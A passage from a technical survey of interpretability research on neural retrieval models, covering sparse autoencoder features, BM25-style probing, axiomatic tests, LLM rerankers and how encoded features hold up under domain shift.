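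The two studies also differ in that Lu and colleagues examined particular heads and tokens, while Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens. In an input of 65 tokens, a signal in one token makes up only a 65th of that average. The BM25 labels for RankLLaMA were also flawed, because their IDFs were calculated from each query's 100 retrieved passages.

Even with good labels and better pooling, a probe might not find BM25 in a model like MiniLM. The model outputs its own relevance score, which correlates with BM25 at only 0.42 to 0.46. A linear prediction of BM25 from that score would have an R² of about 0.2, far below the 0.85 threshold for a strongly encoded feature. A probe can also use the BM25 components the model computes, but these are soft matches, which mix "heron" with similar words like "bird", and IDF values for individual words. A linear probe cannot multiply these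 inputs together, and computing BM25 would require separating exact matches from similar ones and multiplying each count by the right IDF.

Applying Chowdhury and colleagues' probe to MiniLM would test this explanation. If the probe failed to detect BM25 there too, its failure on RankLLaMA would be very weak evidence against a similar computation in the larger model.

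## Features found by sparse autoencoders in dense retrievers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a network's vectors into parts without using labels, and people then try to work out what each part responds to. Probes and patching experiments instead test for a feature that the researcher chose in advance, such as BM25. They can miss a similar feature, such as a soft match that counts "heron" towards "bird", and they don't find features that nobody thought to look for.

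The main retrieval studies apply SAEs to dual encoders and late-interaction models, which encode each passage independently of the query. The resulting features can therefore correspond to a word or topic in the passage, but not to query term coverage or any other property of the match between query and passage.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few features are active at once. A single dimension is hard to interpret because it contributes to many features.

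The SAE's encoder turns a vector $h$ into a much longer list of activations $z$, one per feature, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b$ to minimise the reconstruction loss $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$.

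Suppose $k$ is 2 and the encoder computes 3.1, 0.2, 1.4 and −0.5 for four features. TopK changes these to 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0. The decoder then sums the constant, 3.1 times the first column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and 1.4 times the third. Each column is the direction of one feature. Since the decoder can use only $k$ directions per vector, training favours directions that help rebuild many different vectors.

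The top-k rule comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Other SAEs penalize the L1 norm of the activations in the loss, much as Lasso penalizes a probe's weights. Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Tokens to Concepts* that this penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, which makes the reconstruction less accurate.

### BM25 with features in place of words

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) treated SAE features as a vocabulary and applied BM25 to them. They studied two dual encoders, Contriever and Nomic, and the late-interaction model GTE-ModernColBERT. They froze each retriever, ran it on web text from FineWeb-Edu, and trained an SAE on the last-layer vector of every token. Each SAE had 32,768 features, about as many as BERT has vocabulary entries, with 16 active per token. Training used no queries or relevance labels.

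In the index, each feature's weight for a passage is the square root of the sum of its activations over all tokens. This weight replaces term frequency in BM25, and IDF depends on how many passages activate the feature. Summing the activations worked slightly better than keeping only the largest, so repeated activations carry some information, as repeated words do.

These are the average NDCG@10 scores on 15 BEIR datasets, multiplied by 100. The first two retrievers' own score is cosine similarity.

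| Retriever | Own score | BM25 on its features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 41.5 | 47.4 |
| Nomic | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| BERT without retrieval training | not reported | 24.5 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 41.9, so Contriever's features add a good deal to what plain word matching can do.

For Nomic, the features did better than cosine similarity on eight datasets and worse on six. Their small average gain depends on tuning. Clavié and colleagues tuned BM25's parameters for each dataset, while cosine similarity has no parameters to tune. On the 14 datasets for which they also report untuned results, the features averaged 53.6 with tuning and 52.7 without, compared with 53.0 for Nomic's cosine similarity.

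They infer from BERT's low score that the retrievers learn the necessary information during retrieval training. That is plausible for the last layer, the only one they tested. But Choi and colleagues found that IDF is much easier to decode from BERT's lower layers, so an SAE trained on those layers might score higher.

Part of the gain for Contriever must come from using the token vectors, because Contriever's score is computed from only one vector per text. The gain is largest on LIMIT, a benchmark of simple queries that single-vector retrievers handle badly. The top 20 results contained 2.7% of the relevant documents when ranked by Contriever's cosine similarity, 51.0% when ranked by BM25 on its features, and 94.9% when ranked by BM25 on words. The token vectors evidently contain details that Contriever's score cannot use, which counts against the idea that the score already works like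 BM25 on these features.

### Zipf-like frequencies

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common word occurs about $1/r$ times as often as the most common one. BM25 was designed for this kind of distribution, in which a few terms are very common and most are rare. The Nomic features have a similar distribution over the MS MARCO passages, but more of them are active in almost every passage, and frequency then falls less steeply with rank than it does for words.

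The most common features, like the words "the" and "of", do little to tell passages apart. When Clavié and colleagues removed the most common 1% of features, NDCG@10 on MS MARCO fell by only 1%. It fell by 8% when they removed the most common 10%, which means many fairly common features do help to tell passages apart.

BM25's weighting greatly improves the scores of Nomic's features, which reached 58.2 with BM25 and 38.1 with a plain dot product of the activations on five BEIR datasets. SPLADE-v3, a retriever trained to assign weights to the words in BERT's vocabulary, scored higher with a dot product (56.8) than with BM25 (45.5).

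The Zipf-like shape alone is weak evidence that a retriever has learned something like words, since *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports a similar imbalance between common and rare features in an image encoder. Clavié and colleagues show the curve only for Nomic, so it is also unclear whether retrieval training produces it.

### Features of whole documents

Four other studies trained SAEs on the vectors of whole queries and documents, which a dual encoder compares. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) used the BGE model, and *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) used SimLM. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used mainly e5-large. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) studied medical retrieval with BGE, a medical version of BGE and a Gemini model.

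Most of them changed the training in some way:

| Study | Training text | Added to the basic method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues | MS MARCO | a loss that preserves query-document scores |
| Park and colleagues | MS MARCO | nothing related to retrieval |
| Cai and colleagues | StackExchange | vectors of summaries and other texts written by an LLM |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | CURE, a clinical collection | a loss based on relevance labels |

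The additions can make the features more useful, but they also make it harder to tell what the retriever had encoded by itself. For example, after training with relevance labels, the medical features ranked CURE passages better than BGE's original vectors (57.1 against 53.1, with 64 active features), so they must partly reflect the new labels.

### Lexical and semantic features

Clavié and colleagues sorted their features into three types. About a third are lexical, meaning they respond to a word regardless of context. One is active for "bridge" in the names of different bridges, and another for "normal" in "normal response" and "normal physiology". About a tenth are narrow semantic features, such as one for "buy", "bought" and "purchase". The rest represent broad topics like archaeology or software development.

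BM25 applied to a feature like "buy/purchase" counts synonyms as repetitions of one term. This resembles the soft term frequency that Lu and colleagues found in MiniLM, where words match each other to different degrees instead of sharing one feature.

Most features of whole documents represent topics. In the medical study, these include kidney stones, quality of life and infant health. Park and colleagues describe a query about the "womb" and a passage containing the word "uterus". BM25 failed to retrieve the passage, but both texts activate a feature for uterine anatomy.

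Some features of whole documents seem to follow a word's form. Park and colleagues found one labeled "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts" and another for the different senses of "host". Information about particular words can therefore survive when a retriever compresses a passage into one vector.

### How reliable the labels are

In all of these studies, a language model wrote the labels, usually after reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Gemini 3 Pro assigned the three types in *Latent Terms*, and Clavié and colleagues agreed with all 500 of the decisions they reviewed. But people are more likely to agree with an answer they are shown than to reach it independently. The review also covered only the types, and did not test whether a label predicts where the feature is active.

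Park and colleagues tested the features' interpretability more directly by asking GPT-4.1 mini to find the odd one out among ten passages, nine that strongly activate a feature and one that does not. It was right 86% of the time for the SAE with 32 active features and 46% of the time for SimLM's ordinary dimensions, compared with 10% for guessing. With 128 active features, the SAE preserved SimLM's rankings better, but its features were harder to interpret, and accuracy fell to 76%.

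Graduate students then used the labels to predict which of two passages SimLM ranks higher, and were right at least 90% of the time. However, they also saw the passages, and Park and colleagues do not report how well people do without the labels.

Some of Kang and colleagues' labels describe their features poorly. For a text about the cost of divorce lawyers, one of the most active features is labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". It probably responds to the word "court", which would make it lexical, although the label reads like a confused topic. Another feature, labelled "stimuli, patterns, response, signals, activation", is active for queries about eyeglasses, eucalyptus and children's coughs. GPT-4o-mini may have described the labelling task instead of the texts.

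In the medical study, a language model used each label to predict whether the feature would be active on new texts. Its predictions had a correlation with actual activity of 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections. A list of words with high TF*IDF in the activating texts also reached 0.44 on CURE, which suggests that the written descriptions add little to the words. Five medical experts together reached 0.81, but Bouchacourt and Brison had drawn the 30 features in that test from the 60 with the best automatic scores.

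Cai and colleagues used a similar test, with Qwen3-32B both writing and checking the labels. Their features scored higher than those of an ordinary SAE and an untrained one. The comparison with an untrained SAE is useful because random features can get good labels too, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on two language models while holding the directions or the activation patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Texts on one topic have similar vectors, so even a random direction can pick out texts with something in common.

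Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, top-k, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. If the same is true of retrievers, SAEs are most likely to miss the rare terms that IDF weights most heavily.

Clavié and colleagues do not report BM25 scores for an SAE with random directions. If such an SAE also came close to 52.6 with Nomic, the result would reflect the token vectors more than the particular features the SAE learned.

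### Changing a feature

Only two studies, one by Kang and colleagues and one by Cai and colleagues, changed features to see how the ranking responded. In one test, Kang and colleagues found the feature that a query activates most and amplified it in the relevant documents. With a strong enough boost, a relevant document came first for every query. But amplifying almost any feature shared with the query would raise these documents in the ranking, whatever the feature means. Kang and colleagues also amplified, in each query, the feature that its relevant documents activate most, which improved the ranking until the boost became too strong. Bouchacourt and Brison object that this way of testing is circular, because it uses the relevant documents both to choose the features and to measure the gain.

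Kang and colleagues also chose features by topic and amplified them in individual queries. For a query about the main purpose of a university education, boosting a feature labeled "employment, salary, wages, jobs, bonuses" raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. Boosting a feature for learning raised the number of matching documents from three to five. These are single examples, and Kang and colleagues call the link between features and results correlational.

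Cai and colleagues edited the original document vectors, so their test uses e5-large's own score. For each query-document pair, they removed the part of the document vector along the directions of the features shared with the query. Average cosine similarity fell on all seven datasets. It rose when they instead removed features found only in the document.

Geometry alone could produce the same pattern. If the query vector is (1, 0) and the document vector is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8. Removing the document's first component lowers the cosine to 0, and removing the second raises it to 1, even if neither component means anything. Features that the query activates probably point partly in the query's direction, so removing them should lower the score even if their labels are wrong.

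In a second test, they used 30% of the queries to choose several hundred features that relevant pairs often share, then measured retrieval on the remaining queries. Suppressing these features made the ranking worse on most datasets, and amplifying them left it unchanged or improved it. The exception was a collection of tweets. Choosing and testing the features on separate queries removes the circularity, but this ranking used vectors rebuilt by the SAE, and the test changed hundreds of features at once.

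The medical study divides each score among the features instead of making such edits. The division is exact because the ranking uses the cosine of the activations. For a question about kidney stones and quality of life, four features account for 77% of the top passage's score. But this explains the SAE's ranking, which differs from the original model's.

### The retriever's own score

If both vectors are sums of feature directions, and the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ is left out, their dot product is

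$$\hat{q} \cdot \hat{d} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i(q)\, z_j(d)\, (w_i \cdot w_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. BM25 compares each feature only with itself, while this sum also includes pairs of different features whose directions are similar. It has no separate IDF or saturation, so any such effect would have to be present in the activations already.

Park and colleagues scored SimLM's features in several ways, and their results show how much these differences matter. They report MRR@10 on MS MARCO for an SAE with 128 active features.

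| Score | MRR@10 |
| --- | --- |
| Dot product of the activations | 31.6 |
| BM25-style formula on the activations | 36.8 |
| SimLM's usual comparison, on the rebuilt vectors | 37.1 |
| SimLM's usual comparison, on the original vectors | 41.1 |

The BM25-style formula and SimLM's usual comparison do about equally well on the same features, although they combine the features differently. The formula's good results are therefore not evidence that the retriever itself weights features by rarity or that their effect saturates. To do this well, the formula also needed $b = 3$, far outside BM25's normal range.

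None of these studies reports a direct test of whether the retriever treats word-like features as BM25 treats terms. Such a test would raise the activation of one feature in a document vector step by step and record the retriever's own score. If the retriever worked like BM25, each step would add less to the score than the one before, and equal steps would add more for rare features than for common ones.

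## Evidence from ranking scores alone

Two kinds of test use only a ranker's scores. One compares the scores of two documents that differ mainly in one respect, such as how often a query word occurs. The other checks how well classical features predict the ranker's scores or rankings across many query-document pairs.

A tester can find documents to compare in a collection or make them by editing existing ones. Real documents resemble what the ranker normally receives, but two of them rarely differ in only one way. An edited document can differ from the original by a single word, but it may read unnaturally.

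### Axiom tests of a BERT ranker

Câmara and Hauff (2020), in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, tested nine axioms on the six-layer DistilBERT. They fine-tuned it to rank web documents and then searched the top 100 results for each test query for documents to which an axiom applied. They relaxed the axioms' conditions because few real documents meet the original ones. For TFC1, two documents only had to be about equally long, with one containing every query term at least as often as the other and at least one term more often.

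The table gives the percentage of cases in which each ranker followed the axiom. Query likelihood is a classical formula that, like BM25, ignores word order. The last column shows how often the axiom agrees with human relevance labels in the few cases that include a relevant document.

| Axiom | Query likelihood | DistilBERT | Relevance labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFC1: more query-term occurrences | 99 | 61 | 91 |
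| TFC2: each further occurrence adds less | 70 | 39 | 29 |
| M-TDC: more of the rarer query terms | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| LNC1: fewer non-query words | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LNC2: repeating the whole document does not lower its score | 100 | 0 | – |
| TP: query terms closer together | 39 | 41 | 18 |
| STMC1: other words closer in meaning to the query | 49 | 50 | 44 |
| STMC2: exact matches count at least as much as related words | 70 | 51 | 63 |

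DistilBERT also scored 51% on the ninth axiom, which concerns related words. Guessing would give about 50%, so Câmara and Hauff conclude that DistilBERT does not follow any of the axioms. Yet it ranked documents much better than query likelihood did, with an NDCG of 0.36 compared with 0.26.

The paper's conclusion is too strong for two of the axioms. The TFC1 test has 119,690 pairs, so 61% agreement is very unlikely to be chance, even though many pairs share a query. On LNC2, DistilBERT almost always scored the repeated document lower than the original (the paper gives 0% agreement in a table and 6% in the text). A ranker insensitive to repetition would not be so consistent.

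The LNC1 result is weak evidence about DistilBERT. Query likelihood accounts for document length but also scored only 50%, so this test cannot detect length normalisation even in a formula that has it.

### How a ranker can break axioms and still rank well

Most of the test pairs do not affect ranking quality. Only 1,416 of the TFC1 pairs, about 1%, include a document labelled relevant. NDCG stays the same when two non-relevant documents swap places, so DistilBERT could violate TFC1 on the other 99% without lowering NDCG.

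Some axioms also conflict with the labels. In the pairs for TP that include a relevant document, the axiom favours the wrong document 82% of the time, so a ranker does better by breaking it. (The label figures for TFC2 and M-TDC come from only 17 and 11 cases.)

Another reply is that these tests check one axiom at a time, while a ranker weighs many signals together. A ranker that uses term frequency will still violate TFC1 whenever another signal outweighs it. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2024) compared real documents from a collection of debate arguments. BM25 agreed with TFC1 on only 61.6% of pairs, and five neural retrievers on 59.2% to 61.1%. Term frequency is a central part of BM25, so agreement of about 60% cannot be evidence that a ranker does not use it.

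BM25 may have scored so low because some versions of the test add up the counts of all query terms. By that measure, a passage with "bird" four times should rank above an equally long one with "heron" twice. But with the IDFs from the worked example, BM25 scores the "heron" passage higher, at 6.88 versus 1.69.

In *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) combined the preferences of 20 axioms in a classifier that predicts which of two documents a ranker places higher. On MS MARCO, the classifier was right for 54% to 61% of the pairs from two BERT rankers. This is only slightly better than guessing, but it did little better for BM25 (60% to 64%).

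The combined axioms therefore explain both BERT rankers and a known formula poorly, so the test is too weak to settle whether BERT rankers combine the signals behind the axioms. One reason for the poor fit is that many axioms seldom apply. In a collection of news articles, only about 7% of document pairs were close enough in length for the term-frequency axioms to apply, even with a tolerance of 10%.

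In a more informative experiment, Völske and colleagues also gave the classifier the preferences of other classical formulas. Its accuracy rose above 99% for the classical rankers but only moderately for the neural ones. The neural rankings must therefore depend partly on something these formulas do not measure.

### Matched passages and edited text

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020) looked for such signals with *ABNIRML*, a set of tests for neural rankers. The tests use three kinds of text pairs: real passages that match on one property but differ on another, passages and their edited versions, and pairs taken from other datasets, such as news articles and their summaries.

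Each pair counts as +1 if the ranker scores the first text clearly higher, −1 if it scores it clearly lower, and 0 if the difference is smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring search results. The average lies between −1 and +1. These are some of the results for BM25, a BERT cross-encoder and a ranker based on T5, all on the 2019 TREC passages:

| Difference between the passages | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
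| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher term frequency, same length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.52 |
| Longer, same total of query-term occurrences | −0.35 | −0.07 | +0.04 |
| More relevant, same count of every query term | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.41 |
| Words shuffled | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| Non-relevant sentence added at the end | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.43 |

BERT's scores respond to term frequency more clearly here than DistilBERT's did. If there were no near-ties, +0.54 would mean that BERT followed TFC1 in 77% of pairs. The difference may be because the texts here are short passages rather than long web documents.

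The result in the third row explains much of why neural rankers do better than BM25. When two passages contain every query term equally often, BM25 does no better than chance at picking the more relevant one, while BERT and T5 pick it more often than not. They must rely partly on word order, because shuffling a passage lowers their scores without changing any term count.

The added sentence has the opposite effect to what LNC1 requires. MacAvaney and colleagues say the extra length is unlikely to be the cause, since length alone has little effect on these rankers. They warn that website owners could raise their rankings by appending irrelevant text.

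Dense retrievers also respond strongly to word matches. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built controlled pairs of documents from Wikipedia articles with annotated facts, using 250 queries for each test. Retrievers tended to score a document higher if it repeated the name in the query, spelled it the same way, was shorter or gave the answer earlier. In less than 10% of cases, they scored a text that gave the answer among unrelated sentences above a short text that repeated the name without giving the answer. For the individual effects, the paper reports t-statistics, which divide the average score difference by its standard error and so measure how reliable an effect is, but not how large.

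### Term importance and exact matches in ColBERT

ColBERT adds up one similarity for each query token, so its score is easier to break down than those of most neural ranking models. In *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020) left one word's similarity out of the sum and measured how much ColBERT's ranking of BM25's candidates changed. The ranking tended to change more for rarer words, with a correlation of −0.4 between a word's IDF and the similarity of the rankings with and without it.

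The correlation is modest, but the setting may weaken it. Nearly all of BM25's candidates may contain a rare query word, so leaving it out would have little effect on their order. Other query words can also carry its meaning. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", the vector for "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the passages.

Formal and colleagues also compared how much a query word adds to the score when its best match is the same word and when it is a different word. The gap tended to be larger for rarer words, with a correlation of 0.67. In "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the gap was 0.11 for "of" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". The original BERT already shows this pattern, and fine-tuning strengthens it for rare words. *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) similarly finds that ColBERT gives more weight to words that the query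 and document share, and less to stop words.

Both correlations arise partly because BERT tends to split rare words into more tokens, and both measures add up the contributions of all a word's tokens. Still, the results suggest that ColBERT captures a form of term importance related to IDF, which an axiom test on whole documents could easily miss.

### LLM rerankers and BM25

In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) tested whether LLM rerankers order documents as BM25 does. They used 345 groups of eight news articles. An editor had chosen the articles in each group as sources on one topic, so no retriever affected the candidates. The first sentence of the editor's summary served as the query. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5-mini each ranked the eight articles from a prompt, without fine-tuning for ranking.

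Kendall's τ between each model's ranking and BM25's is the share of document pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. It was 0.19 for Llama, 0.33 for Qwen and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, so the models ordered about 60% to 70% of the pairs as BM25 did, compared with the 50% expected from random orders.

The models' top three articles together contained 5 to 9 percentage points fewer of the query's words than BM25's top three, but 6 to 10 points more than three random articles. The models' rankings are therefore related to query term coverage, though less closely than BM25's. Because all eight articles are on the topic and have no relevance labels, the test cannot show whether the models' rankings are better or worse than BM25's.

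In a second test with relevance labels, Arat and Sefer compared GPT-5.4-mini with a six-layer MiniLM cross-encoder on 123 TREC queries. On average, 74% of GPT-5.4-mini's top three passages and 69% of MiniLM's were relevant, but the two models typically shared only about one of the three. Two rankers can evidently be about equally accurate and still respond to different things.

A reranker can depend on word matching even when its scores agree only weakly with BM25. In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested six rerankers, including GPT-4o, and found that they made more mistakes when the right passage had a much lower BM25 score than the best wrong one. On a dataset of fact-checked claims, the rerankers put a right passage first for 65% to 73% of claims, compared with 66% for BM25. Word overlap may not be the only cause of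 the mistakes, since many of the right passages with low BM25 scores also lacked context needed to understand them.

### Predicting ColBERT's scores from 26 features

The comparison with BM25 uses a single formula, but a regression can combine many features and weight each to best fit the ranker. Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues (2026) did this for ColBERT in *NEAT-IR*, a student workshop paper. They computed 26 classical features, including BM25, coverage, IDF statistics and the positions of query terms, for 48,250 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO (9,650 queries with five passages each). They trained one model to predict ColBERT's scores and another to predict its ranking of the passages. They kept each query's passages in the same data split.

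The features explained only 28% of the variance in the scores, but the predicted order had an NDCG@5 of 0.99 against ColBERT's order. Sukherman and colleagues call this the score–rank gap.

Both results can be true because the order of passages within a query does not depend on the overall level of their scores. Suppose ColBERT scores two passages 20 and 22 for one query, and 28 and 30 for another, while the scores predicted from the features are 24 and 26 for both queries. The predicted order is right each time, but R² over the four scores is only 0.06.

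However, the features only partly reproduced ColBERT's order. Kendall's τ averaged 0.38, so about seven of the ten pairs among five passages were in the same order as ColBERT's, compared with an average of five for a random order. GPT-5-mini and BM25 agreed at least as closely on the news articles, although the data differ.

NDCG@5 hides these errors because it covers the whole candidate list, as it did in the test of the MiniLM reconstruction. Sukherman and colleagues state that a random order would score 0.59, which is correct if exactly one passage counts as relevant. But they do not define the relevance grades used to calculate their score of 0.99. If the grades are ColBERT's own scores, say 25, 24, 22, 21 and 20, a random order averages 0.97 and even the reverse of ColBERT's order scores 0.95.

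Alternatively, only ColBERT's top passage may have counted as relevant. The features would then have ranked it first for at least 97% of queries, and a τ of 0.38 would mean that the other four passages were in roughly random order. It seems unlikely that features could identify the best passage so reliably but contain almost no information about the rest. Graded scores are the more likely explanation, and if they were used, the 0.99 is mostly a result of how NDCG works.

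Even the 28% may overstate how well the features explain ranking. The features that mattered most for predicting scores were the average IDF of the query's terms and the query's length, which cannot affect the order of a query's passages. The TF*IDF cosine and the summed IDF of the matched terms mattered most for predicting that order.

A low R² also does not measure how much of ColBERT's behaviour is semantic, because the 26 features may leave out some classical signals. *Explain like I am BM25* (2023) tries to identify what is missing by adding words to a query so that BM25's top ten resembles a neural ranker's. The added words suggest what the neural ranker responds to.

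### From a score to an internal trace

If adding a third "heron" to a passage reliably raises a cross-encoder's score, the final [CLS] vector must reflect the addition in some way, but it may not encode how many times the word appears. DistilBERT's low scores for repeated documents, for example, could come from encoding length, repetition or unnatural text.

A lack of change in a model's scores is much weaker evidence than a change. When MacAvaney and colleagues replaced relevant passages with the text of the query, the average effect on EPIC, another BERT-based ranker, was only +0.08. But almost every score changed: 1,321 of the 2,501 clearly rose and 1,129 clearly fell, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average.

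A ranker can also encode a feature that has no effect on its scores. Passage length may be such a feature in BERT, whose scores hardly change with length when the query-term counts are equal. BERT likely encodes length as a by-product of tracking word positions.

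## How encoded features change with new queries and documents

Most of the evidence so far comes from rankers trained on MS MARCO and tested on similar questions and web passages. People also use these rankers to search scientific papers, medical literature and news, but MS MARCO scores are poor predictors of how well a ranker will do on these other collections. The *BEIR* benchmark paper (2021) reports that BM25 trailed neural models by 7 to 18 points on MS MARCO but outperformed many of them on other datasets. These results measure only ranking quality, so they don't show which encoded features changed, if any did.

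### Three kinds of shift

New data can differ from the training data in its queries, documents or vocabulary. The queries may be paper titles instead of questions. The documents may be longer or more technical, with different word frequencies. Some words may rarely appear in the training data. *NIR-Prompt* (2022) lists vocabulary overlap and the mix of query types as separate factors in how well dense retrievers perform on new data.

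These shifts affect some classical features more than others. Term frequency and query term coverage depend only on the query and the passage, so a ranker that counts matches correctly can do so in any collection. IDF also depends on the collection. If "patient" occurs in 1% of web passages and 40% of a medical collection, the IDF formula given earlier yields about $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6$ for the web and $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.4$ for the medical collection. A reranker's weights stay fixed, so even if it had learned MS MARCO's IDF values exactly, they would be wrong for the medical collection.

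Most studies switch to a new dataset, which changes the queries, documents and vocabulary together. *MS-Shift* (Lupart, Formal and Clinchant, 2023) instead creates three shifts in the queries within MS MARCO. It compares how well different models retrieve and does not examine their activations, but the same design would suit a probing study.

### Refitted and transferred probes

A researcher who has fitted a coverage probe on MS MARCO can refit it for scientific papers by training a new probe on the ranker's activations for those papers. If the new probe succeeds, coverage is still decodable. The researcher can also transfer the MS MARCO probe by applying it to the papers unchanged, which works only if the ranker encodes coverage in much the same way in both domains.

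If a ranker stored coverage in one dimension for web passages and in another for scientific papers, a probe refitted on each collection would find it in both, but a probe transferred from the web passages would fail on the papers.

A transferred probe can also fail because the new domain shifts all activations slightly, which might make every prediction 3 terms too high. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1.5 terms, R² would be $1 - 3^2/1.5^2 = -3$, even though the predictions correlate perfectly with the true values. Refitting only the intercept $b$ and keeping the weights $w$ would distinguish this shift from a real change in the encoding.

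Testing a transferred probe on new queries also prevents it from scoring well by recognising queries from its training data, although it could still use query length.

Chowdhury and colleagues do not state which kind of probe they used for their test on new data. They write that they "probe the MS MARCO fine-tuned LLMs with BEIR activations", which suggests that they refitted the probes for each dataset. If so, their results show which features can still be decoded, but not whether the models encode them in the same way.

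### Scientific papers and StackOverflow questions

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their four LLM rerankers on two new datasets. They took 200 queries from SciDocs, the part of BEIR that contains scientific papers, and retrieved 100 documents for each with BM25. They took another 200 queries from a dataset of StackOverflow questions, where each query is a programming question and the candidates are other questions that might be duplicates of it. They probed the last layer of each ranker for the same 19 features as before.

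In RankLlama2-7b, the scores were similar on old and new data for every feature except the sum of TF/L. That feature's score was negative on both, so its size means little. Chowdhury and colleagues report the same stability for RankLlama3-8b and RankPythia-6.9b but did not publish the scores.

Much of this stability comes from features that the probes did not find on any dataset, such as the sum and maximum of TF*IDF. It is more informative that features like coverage, which the probes had found on MS MARCO, remained decodable. Comparing two programming questions is quite different from matching a search question with a web passage, so the rankers' encoding of coverage does not seem to depend on the style of MS MARCO. But Chowdhury and colleagues again give no scores within single queries, so the probes may have used the identity of the query here too.

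The stable result for the variance of TF*IDF is harder to interpret. IDF was computed from the documents retrieved for each query, so the labels do not measure how rare a term is in the scientific or programming collection as a whole. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the term rarity the rankers encode suits the new collections.

### Length and word totals in the 13B ranker

RankLlama2-13b was the exception, because its last layer gave high scores for stream length and the sum of term frequency (TF) on MS MARCO but not on the new datasets. The mean of TF was also decodable only on MS MARCO. Chowdhury and colleagues consider stream length and the sum of TF unlikely to influence a ranking decision, and suggest that the larger ranker overfitted MS MARCO during fine-tuning.

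Overfitting does not explain the pattern well. It could make a large ranker use length badly on new data. For example, the ranker could learn that relevant MS MARCO passages tend to have a certain length and then misjudge longer scientific papers. But it would still compute the length of those papers, so a refitted probe should still be able to decode it.

The three features may also all reflect passage length. Longer passages tend to contain more occurrences of the query terms, so the sum and mean of TF rise with length. If the labels counted every word, not just the query terms, as some of the earlier results suggest, the sum of TF would be identical to stream length. The only open question would then be why length can be decoded on MS MARCO but not elsewhere.

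One possible reason is that length is harder to read from the averaged vectors when texts are longer. Length shows up in the average through the first token's share, $v/L$, and $1/L$ changes by about 0.00031 between 56 and 57 tokens but by only 0.000034, a ninth as much, between 170 and 171. Scientific abstracts are typically much longer than MS MARCO passages, so a linear probe could lose the signal even if the ranker tracked length equally well in both. StackOverflow questions may be short, though, and the result for them would then need another explanation.

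The range of lengths might be too narrow, which would lower R² just as a narrow range of BM25 scores does. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report this range for any of the datasets.

The number of examples could also matter. The probes used 500 queries from MS MARCO but only 200 from each new dataset. Each MS MARCO probe had somewhat more than 5,000 pairs. If the number of pairs fell in proportion to the number of queries, each probe on a new dataset would have about 1,200 training pairs to fit 5,120 weights for the 13B model. Probes could still detect features with a strong linear signal, such as coverage, but would miss weaker ones.

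To narrow down the cause, researchers could draw MS MARCO samples that match the new datasets in size and range of lengths, then test whether length becomes undecodable there too. They could also probe the original Llama 2 13B. If length is decodable only on MS MARCO in that model as well, fine-tuning is not the cause.

### Unfamiliar words in first-stage retrieval

Before these probing studies, Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2022), in *Match Your Words!*, tested from the outside whether neural retrievers find documents that contain a query's important words. They studied first-stage retrievers, not rerankers. For each query term $t$, they computed the Robertson-Sparck Jones weight, a classical measure of how well a term separates relevant documents $R$ from the rest:

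$$\text{RSJ}_t = \log\frac{p(t\mid R)\;p(\neg t\mid \neg R)}{p(\neg t\mid R)\;p(t\mid \neg R)}$$

They computed the weight twice, first using the documents that people had judged relevant as $R$ and then using the retriever's top 100 documents. ΔRSJ is the second weight minus the first, and it is negative if the retriever returns too few documents with the term. Suppose "heron" occurs in 80% of the relevant documents, 50% of the top 100 and 0.1% of the others. The weights are 8.3 and 6.9, so ΔRSJ is −1.4.

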